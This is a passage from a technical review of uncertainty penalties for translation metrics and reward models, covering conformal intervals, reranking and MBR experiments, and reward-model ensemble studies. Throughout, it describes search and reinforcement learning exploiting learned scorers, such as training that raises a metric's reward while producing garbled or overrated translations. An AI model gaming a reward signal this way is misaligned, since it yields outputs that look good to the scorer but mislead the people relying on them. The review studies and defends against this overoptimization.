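Ranking candidates by the corrected lower end is the same as using the LCB with λ = 13.3. The correction multiplies every σ by the same factor, so it doesn't change which candidate has the smaller σ. If an overrated translation's σ was too small relative to the other candidates', conformal prediction doesn't fix that.

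The larger λ gives valid coverage, but it can make the choice of translation worse. Suppose one candidate has a mean score of 0.8 and a σ of 0.13, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a σ of 0.10. At λ = 1, the first candidate ranks higher, with a penalized score of 0.67 against 0.50. At λ = 13.3, the second ranks higher, with −0.73 against −0.93, because the difference of 0.03 in σ now outweighs the difference of 0.2 in the mean. In these tests, dropout's σ had almost no correlation with COMET's errors, so such a small difference in σ probably means very little.

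Zerva and Martins suggest that the multiplier can help developers choose an estimator, since for COMET the estimators with low multipliers also tracked the errors better. But the multiplier depends heavily on the scale of σ. Multiplying every σ by ten divides the multiplier by ten without adding information. With dropout, BLEURT's multiplier was 38.72, nearly five times COMET's, although BLEURT's σ tracked the errors much better. The average width of the corrected intervals is a safer comparison because rescaling σ doesn't change it.

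### Coverage within groups

The theorem guarantees 90% coverage on average over all translations, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Zerva and Martins also measured coverage within groups, known as conditional coverage. With dropout and a single multiplier, the intervals contained about 98% of the ratings for English–Japanese but 81% for Tamil–English. Coverage was below 90% for all nine language pairs with English as the target. It was below 50% among translations with a predicted quality of −1.5 or lower.

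They fixed this by computing a separate multiplier for each group. With one multiplier per language pair, dropout's coverage was between 89% and 92% for every pair. For predicted quality, they sorted the calibration cases by score, divided them into bins with a threshold of 100 cases per bin, and computed a multiplier for each bin. This also brought coverage close to 90%.

These repairs matter less for reranking than for reporting an interval to a user. A separate multiplier for each language pair only changes λ, and candidates with very low scores are rarely selected anyway.

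Dropout's intervals also contained too few ratings where σ was smallest, which is a more worrying gap because a penalty favours those candidates. Binning by σ can correct this, but it also changes the ranking. For example, a uniform penalty of 13.3σ would subtract 0.53 from a candidate with a σ of 0.04 and 0.93 from one with a σ of 0.07. If the correction instead subtracted 20σ from candidates with a small σ and 12σ from the rest, the penalties would be 0.80 and 0.84, which removes most of the difference between them.

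### Valid intervals can still be too wide to help

*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) uses a version of conformal prediction that gives a probability distribution for the human rating instead of one interval. A system could take any lower quantile from this distribution, or the probability that a translation falls below an acceptable quality. The paper estimates uncertainty from the distances between a translation and its nearest neighbours in the training data, measured on two predicted quality scores.

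The study covered six language pairs and compared the method with a baseline of normal distributions that all had the same variance. When the data was randomly shuffled, which makes it exchangeable, the method's average calibration error was 1.1% to 2.1%, always lower than the baseline's. On the original training and test split, where the data was evidently not exchangeable, the error was 1.6% to 4.0%, and the baseline did better on three of the six pairs. All the translations were ordinary ones from the same shared task, so the training and test data differed far less than they can when a search selects for high scores.

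The intervals were also very wide. For Estonian–English, a typical 90% interval ran from about 20 to 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. The human raters' instructions define 20 as a translation with a few correct keywords but a different overall meaning, and 90 as one that closely preserves the meaning. Giovannotti also found that the method was no better than the constant-variance baseline at detecting the worst tenth of translations. Good calibration therefore did not help with the task most similar to catching an overrated candidate.

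### Why selection breaks the guarantee

Each interval's coverage guarantee applies to a translation chosen without regard to its score. A reranker chooses the translation with the highest score, so the chosen translation's error is no longer like that of a random calibration case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns in general terms that coverage for such "interesting" cases may be far below the nominal rate.

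If each of 100 independent candidates has a lower bound that holds 95% of the time, the probability that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 0.994. On average, five bounds fail. They fail for candidates whose scores are too high by a large amount relative to their σ, so these candidates are more likely than the others to be selected.

If all 100 candidates are equally good and have the same σ, the one with the largest error always wins. Its bound holds only 0.6% of the time, although 95 of the 100 bounds hold on average. The winner's bound holds more often when the candidates differ in quality. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, it holds roughly 43% of the time, and if quality varies twice as much as the errors, about 72%.

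The LCB's guarantee against large losses in quality assumes that all the bounds hold at once. Conformal prediction can provide this if each candidate's bound is set at a much stricter level. If each of 100 bounds fails with probability 0.05/100, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, even if their errors are correlated. But a failure rate of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the multiplier λ is the largest error ratio in the calibration set, so a single badly misjudged translation would determine it. The method still requires each candidate, before selection, to be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

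### Calibrating on selected cases

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a less wasteful correction that guarantees coverage for the cases a system selects. The correction computes the multiplier from only those calibration cases that would also have been selected in the selected case's place. For a rule that selects the *K* highest scores, these are the calibration cases that score above the selection cutoff.

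Their experiments on drug discovery and hospital stays confirm that ordinary conformal intervals often fail after selection. In one test, they selected patients whose prediction interval for length of stay in intensive care was less than five days wide, and in another, patients whose interval ended below six days. Ordinary intervals missed the true length of stay too often in both groups, at least at high confidence levels, while the corrected intervals had the intended coverage. Selecting by LCB similarly favors narrow intervals and depends on where one end of the interval falls.

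Selection can also make intervals too wide. When Jin and Ren selected the drugs most likely to bind to a target, ordinary conformal prediction was overconfident with one measure of error and underconfident with another.

The method would be difficult to apply directly to reranking. The cutoff for a single winner among 100 candidates is the second-highest score. If about 1% of the calibration translations score above it, a calibration set of 1,000 leaves about 10 usable cases. That is barely enough for a 90% interval, which needs 9, and too few for a 95% interval, which needs 19. The proof also requires the selected case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases even when the other candidates are known. But the other candidates show which sentence the winner translates and roughly how hard that sentence is, while the calibration translations come from other sentences.

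A simpler solution is to calibrate on winners. A developer could run the complete reranking system on 1,000 new source sentences, have people rate the winning translations, and compute the multiplier from the errors on those translations. If later sentences are exchangeable with those 1,000, each later winner is exchangeable with the rated ones, so the ordinary theorem applies. The guarantee would cover only that system, because a different translation model, metric or number of candidates would produce different winners and require new ratings.

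Changing λ would also change the winners, so the developer has to fix it before collecting the calibration ratings. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that the guarantee also fails if someone chooses the confidence level after looking at the data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows that the guarantee can still hold when the developer chooses between several kinds of interval, such as a dropout interval and an ensemble interval, if the selection rule is stable enough. Each interval then has to start from a stricter level than the one the user wants.

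### Intervals that account for the optimizer

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting closer to optimizing a metric. A model predicts how well a protein performs some function, such as fluorescing, and a design algorithm uses the model to search for new proteins with high predictions. This search makes the proposed proteins differ from the calibration data.

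Their solution is to weight the calibration cases. Each case counts in proportion to

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{design}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

the probability that the design algorithm proposes *x* divided by its probability in the calibration data. Cases that resemble the designed proteins therefore have more influence on the width of the interval. The new protein also has a weight. When the calibration data comes from outside the model's training set and the new protein's share of the total weight exceeds α, the interval becomes infinite, because the calibration data contains too little about proteins of that kind.

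In one experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of variants of a virus protein and calibrated its intervals on 10,000 others. Coverage stayed close to the intended 90% as they searched harder for high predictions, but the intervals widened. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins had an infinite interval.

They suggest using the intervals to decide how strongly to optimize. For red fluorescence, the model's average prediction kept rising at every optimization strength they tried, but beyond a moderate strength, the lower end of the interval exceeded the known brightness of a natural parent protein less often. For blue fluorescence, the lower end exceeded the parent's brightness increasingly often up to the greatest strength tried. The lower bounds therefore supported stopping early for red and continuing for blue, which the predictions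 alone did not.

These intervals depend on how the system found an output as well as on the output itself. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) contrasts this with a Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the model and the training data. The same translation with the same score may need a wider conformal interval if it was chosen from 1,000 candidates than if it was the only candidate. A σ that the metric computes from the source and the translation alone cannot reflect this difference.

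For reranking, the weights are fairly easy to estimate if the calibration translations are samples from the same translation model. If a translation scores higher than a share *F* of the model's translations of the same source, selecting the best of *n* multiplies its probability by *nF*^(*n*−1), which is its weight. With 100 candidates, the weight is about 37 for a translation at the 99th percentile, but only 0.003 at the 90th. Almost all the weight falls on the top few percent, so 1,000 rated translations provide about as much information as 20 unweighted ones. Rating selected translations directly would be a better use of the same annotation budget.

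Training changes the probabilities much more. Suppose the original translation model produces a garbled sentence with probability 10⁻²⁰, and training against the metric raises this to 0.2. The weight is then 2 × 10¹⁹, so the interval is infinite for any realistic calibration set, and the lower bound is minus infinity. That is sensible for a sentence unlike any rated translation. But a model can also drift far from its original probabilities while its translations remain good, and those translations would get the same infinite intervals until people rated some of them.

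## Translation experiments: selecting and training with uncertainty

A direct test of uncertainty-penalized scoring would subtract a penalty from a translation metric's scores based on the metric's own uncertainty, then use the adjusted scores to select translations or train a model. It would check whether the translations improved using human ratings, or at least an unrelated metric. A limited search found no such experiment. The closest ones either use the metric's uncertainty for another purpose or use a different kind of uncertainty to select translations.

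The missing test would take fairly little work. Researchers could generate 128 candidates per sentence, score them with a metric that outputs an error estimate in one pass, such as Instant Confidence COMET, and pick a winner at each of several values of λ. If the penalty changed the winner for a fifth of 1,000 sentences, raters would need to compare only 200 pairs of translations at that λ. Anything that weakens the search can reduce exploitation, even an uninformative σ, so the test would need two controls: plain reranking with fewer candidates, and the same penalty with the σ values shuffled among each sentence's candidates.

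### Flagging the worst translations

Glushkova and colleagues came closest to a conservative score when they used COMET's dropout uncertainty to find translations that need human correction. They used English–German translations that three annotators had rated under MQM, 5,058 for tuning and 5,049 for testing. They averaged the three ratings and adjusted them for length, so that a long translation with several small errors wouldn't count as a critical failure. They aimed to find the worst 2%, or about 100 translations in the test set. They gave COMET the output of another translation model, PRISM, in place of a human reference.

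They then ranked the test translations in three ways: by the ordinary COMET score, by the mean of the dropout scores, and by the probability that the quality falls below a threshold chosen on the tuning data. With a threshold of −1, for example, a translation with a mean of −0.2 and a σ of 0.3 has a 0.4% chance of falling below it. One with a mean of 0.1 and a σ of 0.6 has a 3.3% chance, so the third method flags it first despite its higher mean.

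Recall is the share of the targets that appear among the first *N* flagged translations, and precision is the share of those *N* that are targets. All three rankings had about the same recall at very small *N*, but the probability ranking did better as *N* grew. It also had higher precision, especially at small *N*, where a few extra hits change precision much more than recall. With 100 targets, for example, finding 8 instead of 5 among the first 20 translations would raise recall only from 5% to 8%, but precision from 25% to 40%. Glushkova and colleagues show the results as curves without numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The probability ranking's lead over ordinary COMET in recall shrank as they widened the targets from the worst 1% to the worst 20%.

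The comparison with the mean dropout score is the most informative. Both rankings use the same dropout passes, so the improvement must come from σ and the tuned threshold. This is evidence that a metric's uncertainty can improve a decision about translations. But flagging compares translations of different sentences, so σ can help just by being larger for difficult sentences. That doesn't help a reranker, which chooses among translations of the same sentence. The flagged translations were also ordinary WMT submissions rather than translations selected by a search.

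Beck and colleagues had earlier used the predictive distributions of their Gaussian processes for cases where errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose underestimating a translation's correction time is penalized three times as heavily per second as overestimating it. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is then the 75% quantile, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. For a normal distribution, this is 0.67σ above the mean.

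The same reasoning can be used to interpret λ for quality scores. If overrating a translation is 3 times as bad as underrating it, the best forecast is the lower confidence bound with λ = 0.67. A ratio of 9 gives λ = 1.28, and a ratio of 19 gives 1.64. However, this argument applies to reporting a score, not to choosing a translation, because a reader who gets the translation is affected by its quality and not by how much the metric overstated it.

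### Uncertainty in the translation model

Two decoding methods use the translation model's uncertainty instead of the metric's. In *RMBR*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2022) generated 30 candidates per sentence with beam search, which builds several highly probable translations in parallel. They scored each candidate by MBR with COMET plus further terms, whose weights they tuned on separate data. One term is the translation model's log-probability for the candidate, another comes from running the model several times with dropout, and a third is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

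The table gives their results for German–English on two test sets, IWSLT'14 (transcribed talks) and WMT'14 (news).

| Selection rule | COMET, IWSLT'14 | BLEU, IWSLT'14 | COMET, WMT'14 | BLEU, WMT'14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with COMET | 42.53 | 34.55 | 47.10 | 32.93 |
| With log-probability | 41.60 | 34.91 | 46.69 | 33.08 |
| With log-probability and dropout | 41.47 | 34.95 | 47.43 | 33.10 |
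| With log-probability and entropy | 42.04 | 35.24 | 46.24 | 33.16 |
| With log-probability, QE and a language model | 42.24 | 36.19 | 47.34 | 34.29 |

Adding the dropout term to log-probability changed BLEU by at most 0.04 points. It lowered COMET slightly on one test set and raised it by 0.74 on the other. Zhang and colleagues averaged the negative log-probability over the dropout passes instead of computing its spread, so the term measures how improbable the translation is. Log-probability already measures this, which probably explains why the term did so little. Combining the uncertainty terms with the quality terms gave no further gain. The human evaluation compared MBR with different metrics and didn't include any of the added terms.

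On the talks, selecting by MBR with BLEURT instead of taking the most probable candidate raised BLEURT from 15.99 to 22.00, but lowered COMET from 34.22 to 33.10 and BLEU from 34.17 to 33.01. Adding log-probability reduced BLEURT to 19.86 but raised COMET to 35.83 and BLEU to 34.55, both above their scores for the most probable candidate. Favouring translations that the model considers probable thus seems to have limited the exploitation of BLEURT, without any estimate of BLEURT's uncertainty. This fits the theory behind Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling method, which restricts how far selection can move from the model's usual output.

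The exploitation was much worse when the candidates were random samples, which include more unusual translations. On these samples, MBR with BLEURT raised BLEURT from 10.62 to 19.74, while COMET fell from 21.37 to 9.12 and BLEU from 29.33 to 22.81. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results with the log-probability term for random samples, so it is unclear whether the term would have helped where it was most needed.

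*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the translation model's weights. Many different sets of weights can fit limited training data, and a single trained model has only one of them. The method pools candidates from several versions of the model and applies ordinary MBR decoding to the pool. The versions come either from one training run that learns a mean and a variance for every trained weight, or from separate runs.

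On English–German talks, using four versions of a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B, improved translations with the same number of MBR comparisons as for a single version. COMET rose from 76.60 to 77.42 with versions from one training run and to 77.94 with separately trained ones, while BLEU rose from 19.73 to 20.89 and 21.24, respectively. The MBR comparisons used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their representations in a language model, so COMET and BLEU provide a partly independent check. For smaller models trained from scratch on WMT'14, separately trained versions gave a consistent gain for the same number of comparisons, but versions from one run did not. In general, the method worked better when the versions produced more varied translations.

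These gains come from better candidates and a more representative set of stand-in references. The method does not subtract a spread from its scores, and it treats the metric's score for each pair of translations as correct. Averaging over translation models corrects for the peculiarities of one model but not for the metric's errors.

Daheim and colleagues also let the system withhold a translation when the candidates for a sentence had low average scores against each other. This identified poor outputs well when the candidates were random samples. It failed completely with beam search and a single model, probably because beam search produces near-copies that score highly against each other whether they are right or wrong. Versions of a metric can likewise give a translation similar scores that are all wrong.

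### Spending computation where scores are uncertain

Zouhar and colleagues used their Early-Exit COMET to rerank candidates, but they added the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Their aim was to find the candidate with the highest COMET score without running all 24 layers of COMET on every candidate. The algorithm is a bandit method with four steps, in which $\hat y$ is the provisional score after a layer and σ its predicted distance from the final COMET score:

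1. Run the first layer on every candidate.
2. For each unfinished candidate, compute the upper confidence bound $\hat y + \gamma\sigma$ from its latest layer. Zouhar and colleagues mostly used γ = 1.
3. Run one more layer on the candidate with the highest bound. A candidate is finished after its 24th layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computation budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest latest score, ignoring σ.

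Suppose three candidates have provisional scores of 80, 78 and 70 and σ values of 2, 5 and 4. Their upper bounds are 82, 83 and 74, so the algorithm runs another layer on the second candidate. If that layer gives it a score of 76 with a σ of 3, its bound drops to 79 and the algorithm moves to the first. The third gets no more computation unless the bounds of the other two fall below 74.

They tested this on 2,000 sentences for each of eight language pairs, with 200 candidate translations per sentence from the translation model NLLB. Their main baseline fully scored a random subset of the candidates and returned the best. With sampled candidates and 55% of the computation needed to score every candidate, the bandit found the one with the highest COMET score for 71.7% of sentences, compared with 55.9% for the baseline. Its selected translations had an average COMET score of 79.04, compared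 with 78.84 for the baseline and 79.11 for scoring every candidate.

With 15% of the computation, the bandit found the top candidate about twice as often as the baseline (32.1% against 15.1%), but its average score was lower (77.87 against 77.99). The last step may explain the lower average, since the baseline compares only finished scores there, while the bandit may return a candidate because an early layer's estimate was too high. Using a lower confidence bound in that step could reduce such mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues' setup could be used to test this without human ratings, since the final COMET scores are known.

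Such a test would still not measure exploitation of COMET itself. Zouhar and colleagues judged the selected translations only by their full COMET score. If the candidate with the highest COMET score is a fluent mistranslation, a better search algorithm finds that mistranslation sooner.

### Stopping the search early

Another way to save computation is to generate fewer candidates. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, generate them eight at a time, up to 512, and stop early if the best score so far has varied by no more than 0.001 over a window of several batches. With a window of four batches, the system generates at least 32 candidates.

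They call this variation uncertainty, but it measures whether the search is still finding higher scores, not whether the scores are reliable. If the first batch contains a translation that the metric badly overrates, later candidates may never score higher. The best score then stays constant, so the system stops and returns the overrated translation.

The experiments are still useful for studying overoptimization, because they show what happens when the same metric is used to choose from fewer candidates. The table compares reranking all 512 candidates with early stopping at a window of four, on the WMT24 test set. Only CometKiwi is used to select the translations, though xCOMET, one of the other metrics, belongs to the same family. GEMBA prompts a language model to find errors, and its best possible score is 0.

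| Translation model | Candidates | CometKiwi | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All 512 | 0.822 | 39.61 | 0.759 | 4.96 | −7.91 |
| Qwen3 | Early stopping | 0.807 | 40.72 | 0.746 | 5.25 | −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma | All 512 | 0.838 | 43.59 | 0.857 | 3.14 | −3.12 |
| TranslateGemma | Early stopping | 0.830 | 44.57 | 0.853 | 3.17 | −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2 | All 512 | 0.837 | 47.67 | 0.880 | 2.98 | −2.37 |
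| Hy-MT2 | Early stopping | 0.829 | 48.77 | 0.881 | 2.98 | −2.03 |

For all three models, the longer search raised the CometKiwi score and lowered chrF++, which measures overlap with a human reference. For TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2, it also made the GEMBA score worse. This pattern is consistent with overoptimization, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen3, where the longer search improved every metric except chrF++. None of these results includes human ratings. Chen and colleagues instead present early stopping as a way to save time, and it made this setup eight to nine times faster.

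MBR decoding with COMET showed no such pattern. For Hy-MT2, early stopping changed chrF++ only from 49.86 to 49.85 and GEMBA from −1.79 to −1.78. These scores are better than any QE reranking result for that model. A test of an uncertainty penalty should therefore probably start with QE reranking, where a longer search seems to do more harm. The penalty would also have to beat early stopping, which needs no σ and reduces computation.

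Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, studied which sentences gain most from a longer search. They generated 1,024 candidates per sentence for translation from English into Spanish, Russian and German, and measured how much the COMET score of the selected translation rose each time they doubled the number of candidates. For MBR decoding, the diversity of the existing candidates, measured by how low COMET scores them against each other, generally predicted this gain best. For QE reranking, a recent rise in the best score was among the best predictors, but it predicted the gain only modestly well.

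Diversity among candidates differs from the metric's σ, and it may predict exploitation of the metric as well as improvement. Varied candidates are more likely to include an excellent translation, but also one that the metric badly overrates. The MBR experiments used COMET both to select and to evaluate translations, so the COMET score rises whether the selected translation is better or just overrated.

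In the reranking experiments, CometKiwi selected the translations and COMET evaluated them against human references. The best early predictor of the total gain was the entropy of the translation model's predictions. Its correlation with the gain was 0.57 to 0.69 under MBR but only 0.35 to 0.43 under reranking. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues suggest that the match between the selecting and evaluating metrics under MBR may partly explain the difference, and they caution that the MBR gains may not carry over to other metrics.

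### Training against a metric

Training gives a model more opportunity to exploit the metric than reranking does, but the fixes researchers have tried in training don't use the metric's uncertainty either. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a QE metric as the training reward and found that the reward rose while translation quality fell. They attributed this to incorrect translations that the metric scored highly, and subtracted a penalty when simple rules detected one. The language detector and word-alignment check that Liu and colleagues added to MetricX-24 in 2026 work on the same principle.

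The effect of an uncertainty penalty on training follows from the way reinforcement learning updates a model. In a common version, the model generates several translations of a source sentence, and training makes each one more or less probable depending on whether its reward is above or below their average. With the lower confidence bound as the reward, the difference from the average is

$$A(h) = \bigl(\mu(h)-\bar\mu\bigr) - \lambda\bigl(\sigma(h)-\bar\sigma\bigr),$$

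where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the averages over the translations of that sentence. As in reranking, uncertainty that all the translations share cancels out.

Suppose seven of eight translations have a score of 0.60 and a σ of 0.1, and the eighth is a garbled sentence with a score of 0.84. Without a penalty, *A* is 0.21 for the garbled sentence, so training makes it more probable. If its σ is 0.5, the penalty at λ = 1 lowers *A* to −0.14, and training makes it less probable. But if its σ is only 0.2, *A* is still 0.12, so the penalty only slows the exploitation, which can still run to completion over thousands of further steps.

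The penalty also has to work before the model produces the garbled sentence in all eight attempts. At that point every translation has the same score and the same σ, so *A* is zero for each of them. This method then can't train the model away from the sentence, however large σ or λ is.

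## Experiments with a gold scorer: do ensemble penalties stop overoptimization?

Researchers have tested uncertainty penalties much more directly on reward models than on translation metrics. A reward model is built like COMET, but developers train it on choices between two responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can overoptimize reward models and translation metrics alike.

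Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because they would have to rate outputs at every stage of the search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large reward model, the gold scorer. Most later experiments on uncertainty penalties use the same design.

### A large reward model in place of people

The design has four steps:

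1. A language model writes pairs of responses to many prompts.
2. The gold scorer scores both responses, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.
3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these preferences.
4. They optimize against the proxy and track the gold score, which the search never uses.

Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth of them for validation.

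They measure the strength of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized system's responses and the original model's. For best-of-n it depends only on *n*:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is the average logarithm, over the selected responses, of the weight *nF*^(*n*−1) used earlier for conformal intervals, where *F* is the share of responses that score lower. Since log *F* averages −1/*n* for the selected response, the divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for 100 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.4 for 12,500.

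With *d* = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-n closely follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses, and all the gain would be gone at *d* = 5. The formula was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped.

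Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log *d* in place of *d* inside the brackets. But it reaches the same gold score only at a much larger KL divergence, so KL cannot be used to compare the two methods.

If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, the kind that a penalty on epistemic uncertainty is meant to catch.

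### Five reward models and best-of-n

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this design to test conservative scores, with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold scorer of 7 billion. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million (the standard size) or 1.3 billion parameters.

Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same preferences for 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues also reversed a random 25% of the preferences, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

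The experiments compared the average result of the five single proxies with three ensemble scores: the mean, the worst-case score and the variance-penalized score. The search covered up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on a data-centre GPU.

In best-of-n, neither conservative score showed any overoptimization, with or without label noise. The mean did overoptimize with noisy labels. All three ensemble scores, including the mean, raised the final gold score over that of a single proxy by up to about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it. (The paper's abstract says 70%.)

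The results without label noise are a weak test of whether a penalty prevents overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n at the values of n they could run. They used noisy labels to make it more visible.

Among the single proxies, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore cannot rely on its validation loss to tell whether a search will overoptimize it. This is a reason to use an ensemble even without a penalty.

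### Reinforcement learning

For training, Coste and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model in many small steps. PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which is separate from the uncertainty penalty. It lowers the reward of a response *y* to a prompt *x* according to how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x,y) - \beta_{\text{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

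where π is the current model and π_init the original one. If a response has become 1,000 times as probable, the penalty is 0.07 at β_KL = 0.01 and 1.4 at β_KL = 0.2.

Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the remaining overoptimization with no notable loss in the gold score. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which also prevented much of the improvement. At every KL penalty tested, the conservative scores matched or beat the average single proxy. With noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles stayed stable when training continued to 10,000 steps.

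Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like early stopping. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. An uncertainty penalty can in principle do more, because it can lower the reward for unreliable responses while leaving the model free to move toward reliable ones.

The variance within the ensemble supports this explanation. When the language model trained against the mean of five proxies, the variance of their scores nearly tripled without label noise and rose by a factor of about 2.5 with it. The proxies disagreed more on the responses this training produced, so the search did raise σ. With a variance penalty at λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20% under label noise. That smaller rise is less informative, because the penalty rewards low variance whether or not the responses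 are better.

### The penalty weight and the size of the ensemble

Coste and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.5 for the variance-penalized score, but found that a wide range of values worked about as well and suggest that λ may need no tuning. However, the weight of a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, so their results don't justify using 0.5 for COMET or another reward model.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports much greater sensitivity to λ for a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Of the values shown for PPO, 10 worked best. With λ = 0, the method behaved much like an ordinary reward model, and with λ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. The two studies use different uncertainty estimates, so their λ values are not comparable, but the failure at λ = 50 shows that a penalty can be too strong.

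Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth made little difference. The experiments didn't go beyond five.

Ensembles added to the gains from larger proxies and more training data. Even with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the language model, the conservative scores clearly beat a single proxy. In PPO the difference was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000, because the language model changed more slowly when trained against large proxies. The results also held when Coste and colleagues reversed 35% of the preferences.

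### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

Averaging an ensemble's scores cancels part of the members' separate errors, and the penalty then lowers the score where they still disagree. Comparing a conservative score with a single reward model's score measures both effects together, while comparing it with the ensemble mean isolates the effect of the penalty.

Suppose four proxies give a bad response a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a good response 0.9. A search against the fifth proxy alone selects the bad response by 4.1 points. Using the ensemble mean lowers the bad response's score to 1, which reduces its lead to 0.1 but still selects it. The variance of its scores is 4, so the variance-penalized score at λ = 0.5 is −1, and the good response wins. The worst-case score also selects the good response, with 0.9 against 0.

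Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which allow a rough separation of the two effects. A win rate is the share of prompts for which the gold scorer prefers the ensemble's response to a single proxy's, averaged over the five proxies, so 50% means no improvement. These are the results with 25% label noise:

| Optimization | Proxy size | Ensemble mean | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
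| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the improvement. With the largest proxies, averaging alone reaches 22.3 points above 50%, and the penalty adds only 1.5. In PPO, the penalty adds 8.2 points for the smallest proxies, where averaging alone achieves almost nothing, and 6.9 points for the largest.

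The PPO win rates varied by about 3.5 points (one standard deviation) depending on which single proxy the ensemble faced, and the table has only one ensemble of each size, so the exact differences are uncertain. A larger benefit in PPO is still plausible, because training can move much further from the original model than selection can.

The small differences in best-of-n suggest another reason λ hardly mattered there. The ensemble mean is the variance-penalized score with λ = 0, so if its results are close to those at λ = 0.5, the values in between probably don't matter much either.

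Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared averaging with pessimism on school mathematics problems, measuring success by correct answers instead of a gold score. They used five learned judges to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. On average, ensembles of five selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But neither the worst-case score nor the uncertainty penalty was distinguishable from the plain mean. On the 120 test problems, each pessimistic score selected 13 correct answers and the mean selected 12.

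This test was very unlikely to detect a modest benefit, because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct and all 32 answers were wrong for 59% of the problems. Its results are still consistent with what Coste and colleagues found for best-of-n, that an ensemble helps but most of the benefit comes from averaging.

Which of the two conservative scores is used seems to matter less than using either one instead of the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three from a single expression, so they differ mainly in how much disagreement lowers them.

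### Cheaper ensembles

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by having its members share almost the entire network. Their reward model has one language model and three final layers, called heads, that each give a score. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

They trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters against this reward. The proxy was the same size, and the gold scorer had 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO with one reward model overoptimized. The three-headed model avoided most of the decline in gold score and reached a score similar to that of three separate models. It needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three.

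In their main comparison, Ahmed and colleagues tested only the lowest score across heads, so their gold-score results don't separate the effect of pessimism from that of averaging. They chose three heads because they read earlier work as showing no gain from four or five members. But Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth, so more heads might have done better, and would have added very little overhead.

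In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B would take up about 90 gigabytes, while one shared model with ten heads takes 9.34. Only the heads are trainable, with 2,048 parameters each and 20,480 in total.

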